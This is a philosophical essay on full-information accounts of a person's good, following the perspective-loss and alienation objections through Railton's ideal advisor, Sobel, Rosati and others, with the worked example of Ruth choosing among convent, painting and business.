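# Alienation and perspective-loss objections to full-information accounts of value

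## What full-information accounts say about a person's good

According to full-information accounts of well-being, what is good for a person is determined by what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), David Sobel credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire these accounts. Mill held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being. Sobel names nine philosophers who have since elaborated or endorsed such accounts, including John Harsanyi, R. M. Hare and James Griffin.

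A person's good, or well-being, is narrower than goodness in general. Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, distinguishes it from moral goodness because someone could lead an upstanding life and not benefit from it. He asks what benefits a person in itself, which excludes things that help only through their effects, as winning the lottery might by paying for college. Jennifer Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, calls the same thing "prudential value" and describes it as what people try to bring about for others when they try to benefit them.

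### From actual wants to informed wants

The simplest view is that something is good for a person just because they want it. A post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 on the forum LessWrong gives the standard sort of counterexample: someone wants to drink from a glass that they think holds water, but it holds bleach. A defender of the simple view might answer that this person wanted only water. That answer does not work for Sobel's case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She wants this particular man. Ignorance can also hide a benefit, as with someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it.

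In all these cases the person's wants depend on their not knowing something, so the natural fix is to ask what they would want if they knew it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick tried several ways of doing this in *The Methods of Ethics*. He observed that people who know champagne will disagree with them still drink it, because they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance. He therefore proposed that the desirable is what a person would desire given a perfect forecast of having it, "emotional as well as intellectual". But a thing can match the forecast exactly and still have bad consequences. A lack of regret afterwards isn't enough either, since some conduct changes people's desires for the worse, and a man can live "the life of a contented pig" until he dies without wishing for anything better.

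That last worry explains the word "now" in Sidgwick's formula, on which a person's good on the whole is what they would now desire and seek if they accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, all the consequences of every course open to them. The person judges before the pig's life has had its effect on them. Sidgwick allowed that this was an intelligible and admissible reading of "good", and noted that it involved only facts, actual or hypothetical, with no separate judgment of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. Many later writers have adopted the formula without this reservation.

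John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, acknowledged the debt and applied the idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good is the plan they would choose if they knew all the relevant facts and reflected carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan. He assumed that they make no errors of reasoning and have no illusions about what they really want. Actual people have less information, but someone who does the best they can with it follows what Rawls called a subjectively rational plan, and is not at fault if that plan differs from their real good.

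J. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, reports that Richard Brandt defines a good thing as one that a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly represents to themselves all the available information that could affect their desires. Brandt called this reflection value-free because it gives the person facts and logic but no instruction about what to care about. The facts come from the science of the day and from publicly accessible evidence. Murphy (1999) points out that this is less than the full or perfect information in other versions. Brandt's test would therefore seem to miss any harm that nobody has the evidence to detect.

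### The informed self as advisor

Giving people more knowledge changes what they need as well as what they want. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts. Their fully informed counterpart, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out, already knows the time and has no wish to look it up. If a person's good were simply what they would want for themselves with full information, looking up the time would not be good for them, which is plainly wrong. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a larger mismatch in the case of an uneducated labourer. The labourer's informed self has learned mathematics, discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems, and now wants a hard problem to work on. That desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

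Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, met the difficulty by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person, rather than for himself. He supposes that an actual person, A, becomes A+ by acquiring unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of his own constitution, circumstances and history. On Railton's account, A's good is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. More loosely, it is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". A+ wants no further information, because there is none left to get, but he may well want A to seek some.

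Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick and dehydrated, though he cannot tell by introspection that he is dehydrated, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but he would still want himself to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place.

An informed self in this role is an ideal advisor, a fully informed version of a person that says what it wants for the actual, uninformed person. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, the name for theories of this type comes from Connie Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Railton's version is the best known and still draws new criticism, most recently in Xuanpu Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

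The move to advice creates a problem, because an advisor needs some good will, and Shemmer argues that knowledge and instrumental rationality do not supply it. Suppose that the informed self wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual counterpart. Most people would conclude that the informed self is perverse, not that hard work is good for the counterpart. Yet requiring the informed self to be benevolent makes the theory circular, since to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at their well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Railton's wording weakens this objection somewhat. A+ is to consider what he would want if he himself had to take A's place, so he has a stake in the answer. Railton concedes, though, that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside when he does this. He compares this to a measurement that disturbs the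 thing measured, and thinks that it is a reason for caution about people's interests but not for scepticism.

### Why the accounts appeal

Full-information accounts have survived many clever counterexamples. Don Loeb (1995) argues that this is partly because they seem to accommodate two powerful intuitions at once. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must connect with what moves them, and the epistemological intuition is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones.

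Heathwood illustrates the first with Henry, who reads a philosophy book that lists knowledge among the basic goods of life. Henry masters an entomology textbook but finds that he does not care about any of it, never will, and has no use for it. If he is no better off, then whether knowledge benefits people depends on their attitudes. Heathwood also quotes Railton's claim that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage that person even if they were rational and aware.

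The thesis behind this intuition is internalism about a person's good, the view that something can be good for a person only if that person could care about it. It is weaker than the simple view, since it requires only a capacity to care and allows that people often fail to care about what would benefit them. Alexander Sarch (2010) examines the five arguments in Rosati's defence of internalism, which he regards as the most comprehensive, and concludes that none succeeds. A philosopher who thinks that Henry gained something from his beetles, whether or not he cares, will have little reason to explain a person's good in terms of their wants, even informed ones.

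Railton describes an everyday basis for the epistemological intuition. When people want something but wonder whether it is really good for them, they usually suspect that they know too little or that a few striking features have captivated them. Learning that they would still want it for themselves with full information would ease the doubt, while learning that they would not want it would strengthen the doubt, even if the desire stayed.

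The two intuitions fit together easily in the bleach case, because a single fact corrects the drinker's want and the corrected want is recognisably his own. It is less clear that they fit when the information is so extensive that taking it in would change the person.

### Knowing about a life and knowing what it is like

Facts like the one that saves the bleach drinker are not enough for every choice. A person can read everything in print about pineapple and still not know how it tastes to them. In Shemmer's example, someone choosing between two films needs to know what effect each would have on them, and only a person who has seen both could know that. He therefore specifies that a fully informed self would have experienced every possible life open to the actual person. Sidgwick's formula requires only that the person adequately realise the consequences in imagination. But the demand for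 something beyond facts is common, and Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, includes it in the definition itself, which has the person comprehend her possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively".

Suppose a young woman, Ruth, could enter a religious order, become a painter, or take over her family's shipping business. She can find out the income and hours of each life, how many painters give up by forty, and whether the order is likely to close. She needs these facts, because a vivid sense of life in the order would mislead her if the order were going to close in five years. But she cannot learn from them how daily prayer seems to someone who has prayed for twenty years, or what it is like to finish a painting that is finally right. If she goes by the facts alone, she has to judge the rest by her present tastes, and prayer may merely bore her now.

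Her tastes would also change. Rawls remarks that in choosing an occupation, a person also chooses, in effect, their later wants and aspirations. In the order, Ruth would come to value obedience and silence. As a painter, she would care about her work more than her comfort, and perhaps more than her friends. In business, she would take pride in a firm that feeds two hundred families, and might find the other two lives self-absorbed. Knowing what each life is like therefore includes knowing how things would matter to the person she would become. To say which life is best for Ruth, an ideal advisor seems to need this knowledge of all three lives, as well as the facts, and then has to compare the lives.

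### What the advisor's verdict settles

Suppose Ruth's ideal advisor manages the comparison and wants her to paint. On the constitutive reading of a full-information account, that desire makes painting good for Ruth. On the evidential reading, the desire is fallible evidence that painting is good for her, and something else makes painting good for her.

David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out and disputes, illustrates the difference with a watch. People who want to know the time have reason to check the watch's battery, because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and they would have no such reason. Enoch infers that improving a person's information makes sense if their wants track an independent fact about their good, but looks unmotivated if their wants create that fact. Sobel replies with the example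 of testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The tester might sensibly cleanse the person's palate between samples and vary the order, to ensure that the person is responding to the flavour as it really is. The tester need not suppose that any flavour is best for that person apart from what they like. The reply works for ice cream, and it shows that there can be a reason to idealise even on the constitutive reading. It applies to Ruth's choice only if someone could sample all three lives equally clearly.

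Railton's own position does not fit either reading exactly. He holds that clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. Similarly, an ideally informed physicist would correctly estimate the chance of a radioactive decay, but the estimate would not determine the chance. However, Railton identifies the relevant facts as the ones the advisor would draw on in forming a view, so his definition still refers to the advisor.

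An objection can do more damage to the constitutive reading than to the evidential one. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that a theory meant to define a person's good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for discovering that good needs only reasonable accuracy. Suppose no possible advisor could compare Ruth's three lives. On the constitutive reading, none of them is best for her, because there is no verdict to make it so. On the evidential reading, one of them may still be best, and a less than ideal advisor might still be worth listening to.

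Critics, most prominently Sobel and Rosati, have developed two kinds of objection. The perspective-loss objection is that a fully informed self has no single standpoint from which it could fairly compare the lives it knows. The alienation objection is that the informed self, or its verdict, is too foreign to the actual person to determine what is good for that person.

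## Whether one mind could come to know many different lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable, and part of his case is that no single person could acquire the knowledge that Ruth's ideal advisor needs of her three lives. From the summary by Muehlhauser and crazy88, his reasoning comes to this:

1. An ideal advisor has to evaluate all the lives open to the actual person.
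2. Only someone who has experienced certain of those lives can evaluate them.
3. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias, as its own subject would.
4. So an advisor who gathers the experience she needs will lose the ability to experience some of the lives properly.
5. So no single informed self can know all the lives that it has to compare.

Line 1 only restates what a full-information account requires of an advisor, so the dispute is over lines 2 and 3. How much they weaken the account depends on how the advisor learns.

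### Learning about the lives from descriptions

The advisor might try to learn about the lives without living any of them. Ruth can ask a few nuns what they think of convent life, but the advisor has a complete record of what Ruth herself would do and feel there: how many mornings she would wake up glad, what she would write to her sister at fifty, and whether at seventy she would think she had chosen well. Reading this record would leave the advisor's judgement largely unchanged, so she could then read about Ruth's life as a painter. But if Sobel is right, she still wouldn't know what Ruth's gladness is like.

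The philosopher L. A. Paul's work supports the idea that this gap matters. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have already done it. The friends drink only animal blood and would never go back, but they insist that a human cannot understand what it is like. Paul thinks their reports have some value, but that "such guidance only goes so far". Relying on the friends alone is also suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

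Small choices can have the same structure, as with the untasted pineapple. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk published on the website Edge, Paul uses the durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people find repulsive and others call the king of fruits. She also uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who grows up in a black-and-white room with all the scientific literature on colour. When Mary first sees a red fire engine, she learns what it is like to see red. Mary is the closest of these characters to an ideal advisor, because she already has every fact that anyone could write down for her.

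Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it gives someone knowledge they could not have gained any other way, and personally transformative if it deeply changes who they are. Eating a durian is only epistemically transformative, while becoming a vampire is both. Her real-life examples of both are getting a cochlear implant, for a deaf person settled in the Deaf community, and having a first child. Sobel's argument relies on both features. If no experience were epistemically transformative, the advisor could learn everything from descriptions, and if none were personally transformative, she could live one life after another without her tastes changing.

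However, Paul is writing about rational choice, not about what makes a life good for someone. She claims that a person cannot rationally choose such a life by weighing up what it would be like, and suggests that they choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become. Villiger (2024) lists several of the many replies to this claim.

She also leaves open whether Mary lacked a fact or an ability, such as the ability to imagine red things. If it was an ability, a defender of Railton can reply that A+ has unlimited powers of imagination by definition and would not need to see the fire engine. That reply is more convincing for red than for faith. Someone can picture red without coming to like it, but it is unclear whether anyone could fully imagine what obedience means to someone who has been a nun for twenty years and remain indifferent to it.

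A more modest reply is that the advisor doesn't need to know everything about what a life is like. Most of any life consists of things that Ruth already knows, such as tiredness, friendship, boredom and the pleasure of being good at something. She has prayed, though not for twenty years. And nobody has to serve thirty years in prison to know that it would be worse for Ruth than painting. So imagination, other people's reports and partial acquaintance are enough for many comparisons. They may not be enough for the choice between painting and the convent, where the unfamiliar parts could matter most.

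Partial acquaintance is also an awkward stopping point for a full-information account. If idealizing is meant, as Sobel holds, to show the informed self what an option would really be like, an advisor who only half understands life in the convent ought to find out more.

### Living the lives one after another

An advisor who wants the experience itself could live the lives one after another. Ruth's advisor enters the convent at twenty-two and stays until she dies. She then returns to the age of twenty-two with her memories intact, becomes a painter, dies again, and goes back to take over the shipping business. She learns exactly what convent life is like for Ruth. But she comes to painting with memories of a convent life, which Ruth would not have.

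Part of the damage comes from what the advisor now knows. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, points out that if all of a person's possible lives include 1963, the assassination of President Kennedy can have its genuine effect on the advisor only the first time she learns of it. The same is true of a first love, and of any life that depends on not knowing the alternatives. A fisherman in a village that nobody leaves may be content partly because leaving has never occurred to him. An advisor who has spent sixty years in Paris cannot find out what that contentment is like by moving to the village.

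Her tastes will have changed too. After decades of obedience she may find a painter's absorption in her own work vain, and after decades of painting she may find the convent stifling. Suppose that she would rate painting 8, the convent 7 and business 6 if she came to each of them fresh, and that having lived any other life beforehand takes 3 points off. There are six sequences in which she could live the three lives (3 × 2 × 1), and her ratings depend on where she starts:

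| Life lived first | Convent | Painting | Business | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convent | 7 | 5 | 3 | Convent |
| Painting | 4 | 8 | 3 | Painting |
| Business | 4 | 5 | 6 | Business |

Each row covers two sequences, since the remaining two lives can come in either order. Whichever life the advisor leads first comes out best. Ten lives can be led in 3,628,800 sequences, and a real person has far more than ten lives open to her. A full-information account gives no basis for choosing one sequence as the one that counts.

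The tester in Sobel's ice-cream example varies the order of the flavours, and varying the order of the lives helps with these figures. Across all six sequences, painting averages 6, the convent 5 and business 4, which matches the ranking the advisor would give if she came to each life fresh. But this works only because every life loses the same number of points when it comes later. If painting lost 6 points instead of 3, its average would fall to 4 and the convent would rank first, even though the advisor would still rank painting first if she came to each life fresh.

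One advisor could not carry out the test. If she went through all six sequences, she would have lived eighteen lives in a row and come fresh only to the first. The test needs six separate advisors, who would disagree. This problem resembles Sobel's "too many voices" objection, in which informed versions of a person from different times of life give conflicting advice.

A defender of the account can reply that even if one life can spoil another, the effect might run in only one direction. If a business career made convent life unbearable but convent life did no harm to a business career, the advisor should start in the convent. As long as the spoiling never runs in a circle, whether between two lives or through a longer chain, some sequence leaves every life intact, and the advisor has a good reason to choose it. Tastes may sometimes work like this, but knowledge doesn't, because the advisor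 enters each later life knowing how the earlier ones went. Living in series therefore fails whenever each of two lives depends on not having lived the other.

### Forgetting each life before the next

The amnesia model removes this difficulty. The advisor lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next as though it were her only one, and recovers all the memories at the end. She learns of Kennedy's death for the first time in each life, and the order of the lives no longer affects them because she starts each from the same point. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, Sobel himself presents this model as the most plausible way for an advisor to get the experience she needs.

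Campbell develops his own version, which he compares to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer vividly recalls on waking. His advisor can revisit the lives as often as she likes and compares them two at a time. A life scores two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. This gives her a ranking even if she can't separate X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is better than Z, since X then gets 3 points, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1. Ten lives need only 45 comparisons. Loeb had worried that repetition would make an advisor bored or bitter, but someone who has forgotten all her earlier visits experiences each one as the first.

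Campbell, though, ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel from the inside, which is narrower than a person's good. He expects any competent judge who had the same experiences to give roughly the same ranking. He allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, which most people's informed selves would hopefully not want for them. So his advisor could complete all 45 comparisons and still have to work out what to want for Ruth.

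The trouble with the amnesia model starts when the advisor's memories return. Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, especially for someone with a different outlook, and Sobel argues that the advisor might therefore be unable to evaluate the lives adequately. While Ruth was in the convent, evening prayer held her whole attention. The advisor now remembers it alongside forty years of haggling over freight rates and a painter's irritation at being interrupted by bells, so although she knows that prayer absorbed her, she may no longer be able to feel why.

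People often cope with a mild form of this. A woman of fifty can remember being in love at sixteen, know that it mattered enormously, and take that into account when she advises her daughter. She may also find it slightly ridiculous and underrate it. Campbell considers an extreme case, an obtuse advisor who is fully absorbed in each outlook while she lives it but cannot appreciate it once she has left it. He thinks that experiencing so many outlooks would make her less obtuse, and that an ideal memory and repeated comparisons would correct any distortion that remained. He may be right, but if living these lives makes her less obtuse, it changes her as a judge as well as informing her, and the amnesia was supposed to stop one life from affecting her view of another.

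A lot depends on how much of each life the advisor's memories preserve. They preserve some things well, such as the smell of incense, which no description could have supplied, but they may not preserve the way things mattered to her. If she recovers the nun's devotion at full strength, she also recovers the painter's and the shipowner's convictions, and has to judge under the influence of all of them at once. If she remembers only that she was devoted, she has something closer to an excellent description that she wrote herself. That may be good enough to judge by, but then it is less obvious that she had to live the life to get it.

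Shemmer states the difficulty more strongly. He summarizes Sobel and Rosati as arguing that a fully informed self would have to occupy conflicting points of view simultaneously, which is impossible, and he accepts this as a successful argument against the account as he has stated it. Campbell agrees that nobody could fully appreciate, at the same moment, a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it. But he replies that nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment either, and people still compare them. He is right that people can compare two experiences without fully appreciating both at once. However, the ice cream case is easier because enjoying one flavor doesn't give anyone a reason to despise the other.

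Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor insane. After three lives she would wake up with perhaps 180 years of memories, and an advisor with more lives to compare would have far more. Defenders could reply by stipulating that the advisor stays sane, since full-information accounts already stipulate that she makes no errors of reasoning. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that perhaps every version of the person who is similar enough to set the standard for their good would go mad, which would leave no suitable advisor.

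Even if a sane advisor is possible, whatever keeps her sane could affect her advice. If the memories hardly move her, she has lost much of what she lived those lives to learn. If she is much tougher than Ruth, she may recommend the riskiest life because remembered failures don't trouble her.

One commenter on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post objects that talk of madness treats the advisor too much like a human being. The objection is fair on the evidential reading, because a more resilient mind, quite unlike Ruth's, might be better at discovering what is good for her. But on the constitutive reading, the advisor's desires count because she is a version of Ruth, so a defender cannot simply replace her with such a mind.

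### Whether living a life makes someone a better judge of it

An advisor has reason to seek first-hand experience of these lives only if it improves her judgement. In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post about his proposal for extrapolating people's wishes, Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether it does. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin an absolutely great idea, but he does not want an informed version of himself to treat that overpowering motivation as a reason to give him heroin. The addict knows more than Yudkowsky about what heroin is like but seems a worse judge of whether to take it.

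The example of the addict undermines the thought that people must be right about a life because they are judging it from the inside. It does not refute the premise that judging some lives well requires first-hand experience, because it shows only that such experience isn't sufficient. Someone who has never taken heroin may still be missing something. The addict also illustrates well how one life can spoil another, since he would find it hard to take an ordinary working day on its own terms.

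A defender of first-hand experience could answer that addiction is a special case, because the drug acts directly on the addict's wants and adds little to his understanding. But it is hard to say where such cases end, since twenty years of daily prayer also change what a person wants, partly by habit, and a sceptic could regard the nun's devotion as another effect of her way of life. On the evidential reading, an investigator can look for other evidence, such as how addicts and nuns fare in health, friendship and work. On the constitutive reading, there is no independent fact about Ruth's good for that evidence to support, so the account needs some other way to tell insight from conditioning.

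Yudkowsky suggests asking how a person's current values judge future experiences, including what they now think about acquiring new desires and satisfying them. Ruth might welcome the idea of becoming devout and be horrified by the idea of becoming addicted, and the procedure could then treat those two changes differently. It would use an abstract model of each life to predict how Ruth would react. Nobody would live through any of the lives, so none could spoil another and there would be nothing to forget. Yudkowsky also wants to keep the model abstract for a moral reason, because a fully detailed simulation might create a person.

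This takes the advisor back to judging lives from something like descriptions, by Ruth's present values. Krister Bykvist takes nearly the opposite view in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He holds that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while they are leading it, not on how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. He also gives up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for them. On his view, Ruth's present boredom with prayer would not count against the convent if she would be happy with her life there.

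Yudkowsky admits that his suggestion moves the difficulty about experience without solving it. The model has to give weight to Ruth's future selves without taking over their cravings at full strength, and nobody has specified how to build such a model. It also has to place values on conscious experiences without having such experiences itself, and he wrote that he had no good idea how to do that.

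## Whether a fully informed self has a standpoint from which to judge

Suppose one of these methods works, and Ruth's advisor knows all three lives as well as Ruth would from living them. She must still want one of them for Ruth more than the others, and what people want depends on what they are like. A patient person may enjoy fishing, and a proud one minds taking orders. Someone's perspective, in this sense, is the set of traits, concerns and sensibilities through which they find things attractive, dull or repellent. Rosati's version of the perspective-loss objection depends on these traits.

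Rosati connects full-information accounts with an ideal she calls a "birds-eye point of view". People often think they could evaluate their options well if only they knew, all at once, what each possible life would hold and what it would be like. They imagine a standpoint they could occupy themselves that takes in the points of view they would have in each of those lives. Comparing lives this way differs from looking down from a hilltop to see which of two valleys is longer, because how attractive a life looks, unlike the length of a valley, depends on the viewer's tastes.

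Norlin compares value with colour. On a standard account, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Similarly, someone who explains value through human responses can say that what is good for Ruth is whatever would look good to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Ruth seems the obvious person, and knowing her options seems an obvious condition. But learning what it is like to be a nun may change the person making the judgment, whereas better light doesn't change the viewer's eyes.

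### From suitable traits to no standpoint

In outline, Rosati argues as follows:

1. To compare several lives fairly, an advisor has to appreciate each of them fully.
2. To appreciate a life fully, she needs the traits of someone suited to it.
3. The traits suited to one life can conflict with the traits suited to another.
4. If she keeps one set of traits, she misjudges the lives that call for a different set.
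5. If she keeps none of them, she has no basis for preferring any life to any other.
6. So, when lives differ this much, she cannot compare them fairly.

The argument does not apply to every choice. Norlin points out that people's tastes will be the same whether they eat licorice ice cream or peach. He contrasts this with someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness", who is also choosing which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. The obtuse woman enjoys her food at a dinner where another guest is close to tears. A sympathetic advisor cannot appreciate that evening as the obtuse woman does, because its comfort depends on not noticing the other guest's distress. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would, in Norlin's summary, have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer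 one.

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows why a full-information theorist has trouble resisting line 2, though it may look too strong. One of his examples is Dave, a lonely man who has never thought of getting a cat and would be much happier with one. Dave's lack of interest seems to be a mistake that information would correct. Information may not be enough to make a person want to attend opera, since they might need to hear some first, and certain tastes also take training. Sometimes the obstacle is a trait. A man too shy to enjoy being a comedian, or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, might find either immensely rewarding if he changed. If Dave's ignorance is a reason to correct his wants, shyness seems to be a reason to correct the other man's.

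It is difficult to say which traits need correcting. Noggle remarks that if he became more spiritual, he might want a life of asceticism and meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy and get an M.B.A. Beliefs have a neutral test, since a belief is correct if it is true. But to call the spiritual traits correct, we would already have to know that meditation enriches a life more than business does, and the account was supposed to explain what enriches a life. To avoid this circularity, a theorist has to let the advisor consider every option from the point of view of every kind of person she could become, which leads to the conflict in line 3.

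Shyness is an easier case than most because many shy people wish they were bolder, so their own wants supply the standard. Ruth has no such wish about her boredom with prayer.

Line 5 concerns an advisor who escapes the conflict by giving up all of these traits. She would know that evening prayer absorbs the nun and that the shipowner thinks it a wasted hour, but she would not be inclined to side with either. Murphy quotes a related point from Sobel, that the limitations a full-information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as people do. Ruth might treasure a finished painting partly because her years are limited and she could easily have failed. Murphy compares Sobel's criticism with one that Michael Sandel and others make of Rawls's theory of justice, that the people in Rawls's imagined choice are too detached from the particular contexts that make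 decisions possible.

A defender could give this advisor a rule instead of a personality, such as "choose the life that its subject would find most satisfying". The advisor could then reach a verdict. But whoever wrote the rule would have decided what makes a life good, and the account would no longer depend on what Ruth would want if she were fully informed.

### Three selves who agree on the facts

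The scores below are invented. Each row shows how a fully informed version of Ruth, with the traits suited to one of the three lives, would rate all three lives on a 10-point scale.

| Who is judging | Convent | Painting | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as a nun | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ruth as a painter | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Ruth as a shipowner | 2 | 7 | 10 |

The advisor who lived the lives in sequence gave varying ratings because one life had spoiled her experience of the next. Here no one's experience has been spoiled, and all three selves know the same things, including how each life feels to the woman who leads it. Yet each still ranks her own life first. More information could not resolve their disagreement, since they already have all of it, and nothing they know determines whose scores to use.

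Norlin observes that philosophers tend to equate full information with a perspective from which things look the same to everyone, though one can accept either without the other. A relativist can say that painting is good for one person and prayer for another. But this doesn't help Ruth, because all three rows belong to her.

One option is to use only the score each self gives her own life, which produces a three-way tie at 10. Bykvist's view that a life's value for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it would support this. Another option is to add up the columns, which gives the convent 15, painting 22 and business 15. But the sum is meaningful only if a point from the nun is worth the same as a point from the shipowner. Muehlhauser and crazy88 raise this problem for a person's informed selves at different times, and liken it to the familiar problem of comparing different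 people's well-being. If a point from the nun is worth three from either of the others, the totals become 35 for the convent, 32 for painting and 17 for business. The nun's ranking is the same either way, so we can't tell from her preferences which totals are right.

Noggle rejects the theory, but he suggests that the most sensible way for it to select among the desires of all these possible selves is by strength. In the table, the strongest preference is the nun's, who favours the convent over business by 9 points. Selecting by strength also requires a common scale, and it favours fervent temperaments. The desires of a calm woman who would be thoroughly content in shipping could be outweighed by those of a version of herself who feels everything intensely.

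Using Ruth's current perspective, at twenty-two, might seem more natural, though Muehlhauser and crazy88 say that treating one moment in a person's life as authoritative seems ad hoc. The charge is weaker here because Ruth has to make the choice at twenty-two. Still, her tastes were different at nineteen, and if line 4 is right, she will underrate any life that calls for traits she lacks. Loughran adds, in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, that people with different upbringings would react differently even to full information. For example, Ruth's informed self might have wanted her to pray if she had grown up beside the convent instead of the docks.

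A defender can accept that what is good for people depends partly on what they are like, which in turn depends on accidents of upbringing. That is easy to believe about a taste in food but harder to believe about Ruth's choice, since whichever life she enters will replace many of the tastes her upbringing gave her.

Ruth may also have ideals about what sort of person to become, which her advisor could use to choose a row. Rosati argues that full-information accounts cannot deal properly with such questions, because they identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivations. If Ruth believes that a life of service is finer than a life of self-expression, even though she would enjoy it less, that belief gives her advisor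 some guidance. The reply works if she has such ideals and full information leaves them intact. But the painter and the shipowner have ideals too, and Ruth may have taken hers from her parents without testing them.

### One set of facts, many ways to present them

Even if everyone agreed to use a single row of the table, the advisor's wants could still depend on how she pictured the facts. Velleman raises this objection against Brandt's test of repeated, vivid reflection. Brandt wants the resulting changes in desire to come from the content of the information. Velleman argues that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that what they want can differ as a result. If he is right, there is no single answer to what someone would want if informed.

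Suppose Ruth learns that 38 out of every 100 painters give up by the age of forty. The same fact could be stated as 62 out of every 100 still painting at that age, which may well encourage her more. Because the content is the same, Brandt's restriction does not determine which version she should use. Giving her both probably solves the problem for a pair of sentences.

There is no complete list of the ways a whole life could be represented to a fully informed self. A year of poverty could be presented to her as a sum of money, a film of a cold room, or a story that an older painter tells with a laugh. Requiring more vividness doesn't settle how vivid each part of the life should be. Forty years in a freight office might include one terrible night when a ship sinks, and that night is much easier to picture vividly than the other fourteen thousand or so. A representation that gave every day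 its proper length would take forty years. To make a shorter one, someone has to decide which days matter. An advisor who has lived the forty years has the same problem later, because she compares the lives from memory and cannot recall every day at once.

The selection problem brings back the problem of perspective. One could tell Ruth that the nuns kneel on a stone floor at five each morning, or that they keep watch with God before the day begins. The first description leaves out what the nun cares about, while the second means little to a shipowner who lacks the nun's sensibility. Wording that sounds neutral may therefore inform one self better than another.

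Often it makes no difference how the information is presented. The thirsty man will stop wanting to drink the bleach however anyone describes it. If Ruth's informed preference for painting survived a wide range of presentations, a defender could reasonably ignore the few odd ones that reversed it. When the presentations divide more evenly, the division is, on the evidential reading, a reason for less confidence. On the constitutive reading, either there is no fact about which life is better for her, or her good depends on someone's choice of words and pictures.

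A similar problem arises in economics, where studies have found that people's choices change with the wording of the options. Some economists have hoped to set these effects aside and identify the preferences people would have without ignorance or error. Critics object that this assumes a consistent rational agent inside each inconsistent person. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends such theories against this "objection from inner rational agents" and against the objection that reconstructing people's informed preferences is not feasible. Velleman's argument would remain even if reconstruction were easy, because Ruth might have several sets of informed preferences.

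### Information as a cause and as a reason

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, also argues that how information is presented creates problems for these theories, and he traces their failure to the causal role they give information. He begins with cases where information clearly helps. Someone wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher thinks of becoming a lifeguard, then learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases the later desire seems better than the earlier one, and the information seems responsible for the improvement.

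In these cases, the new fact gives the person a reason to change their mind because it bears on something they already cared about, such as punishing the guilty or earning a living. But information can also change a desire without giving any reason to change it. Suppose Ruth learns that the pigment carmine comes from crushed insects, and from then on the sight of a paint tube makes her feel sick. Her belief is true, and she pictures the fact vividly. Learning it has ended her wish to paint, but this hardly shows that painting would have been bad for her if she had never found out.

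Loeb argues that Brandt's theory fails to satisfy the epistemological intuition that informed motives are better than uninformed ones. The carmine case suggests why, since Ruth's wish to paint would not survive Brandt's test. Repetition can also have odd effects in the other direction. If she repeatedly pictures her sister crying at the convent gate, the picture may stop upsetting her, although she has learned nothing new about her sister.

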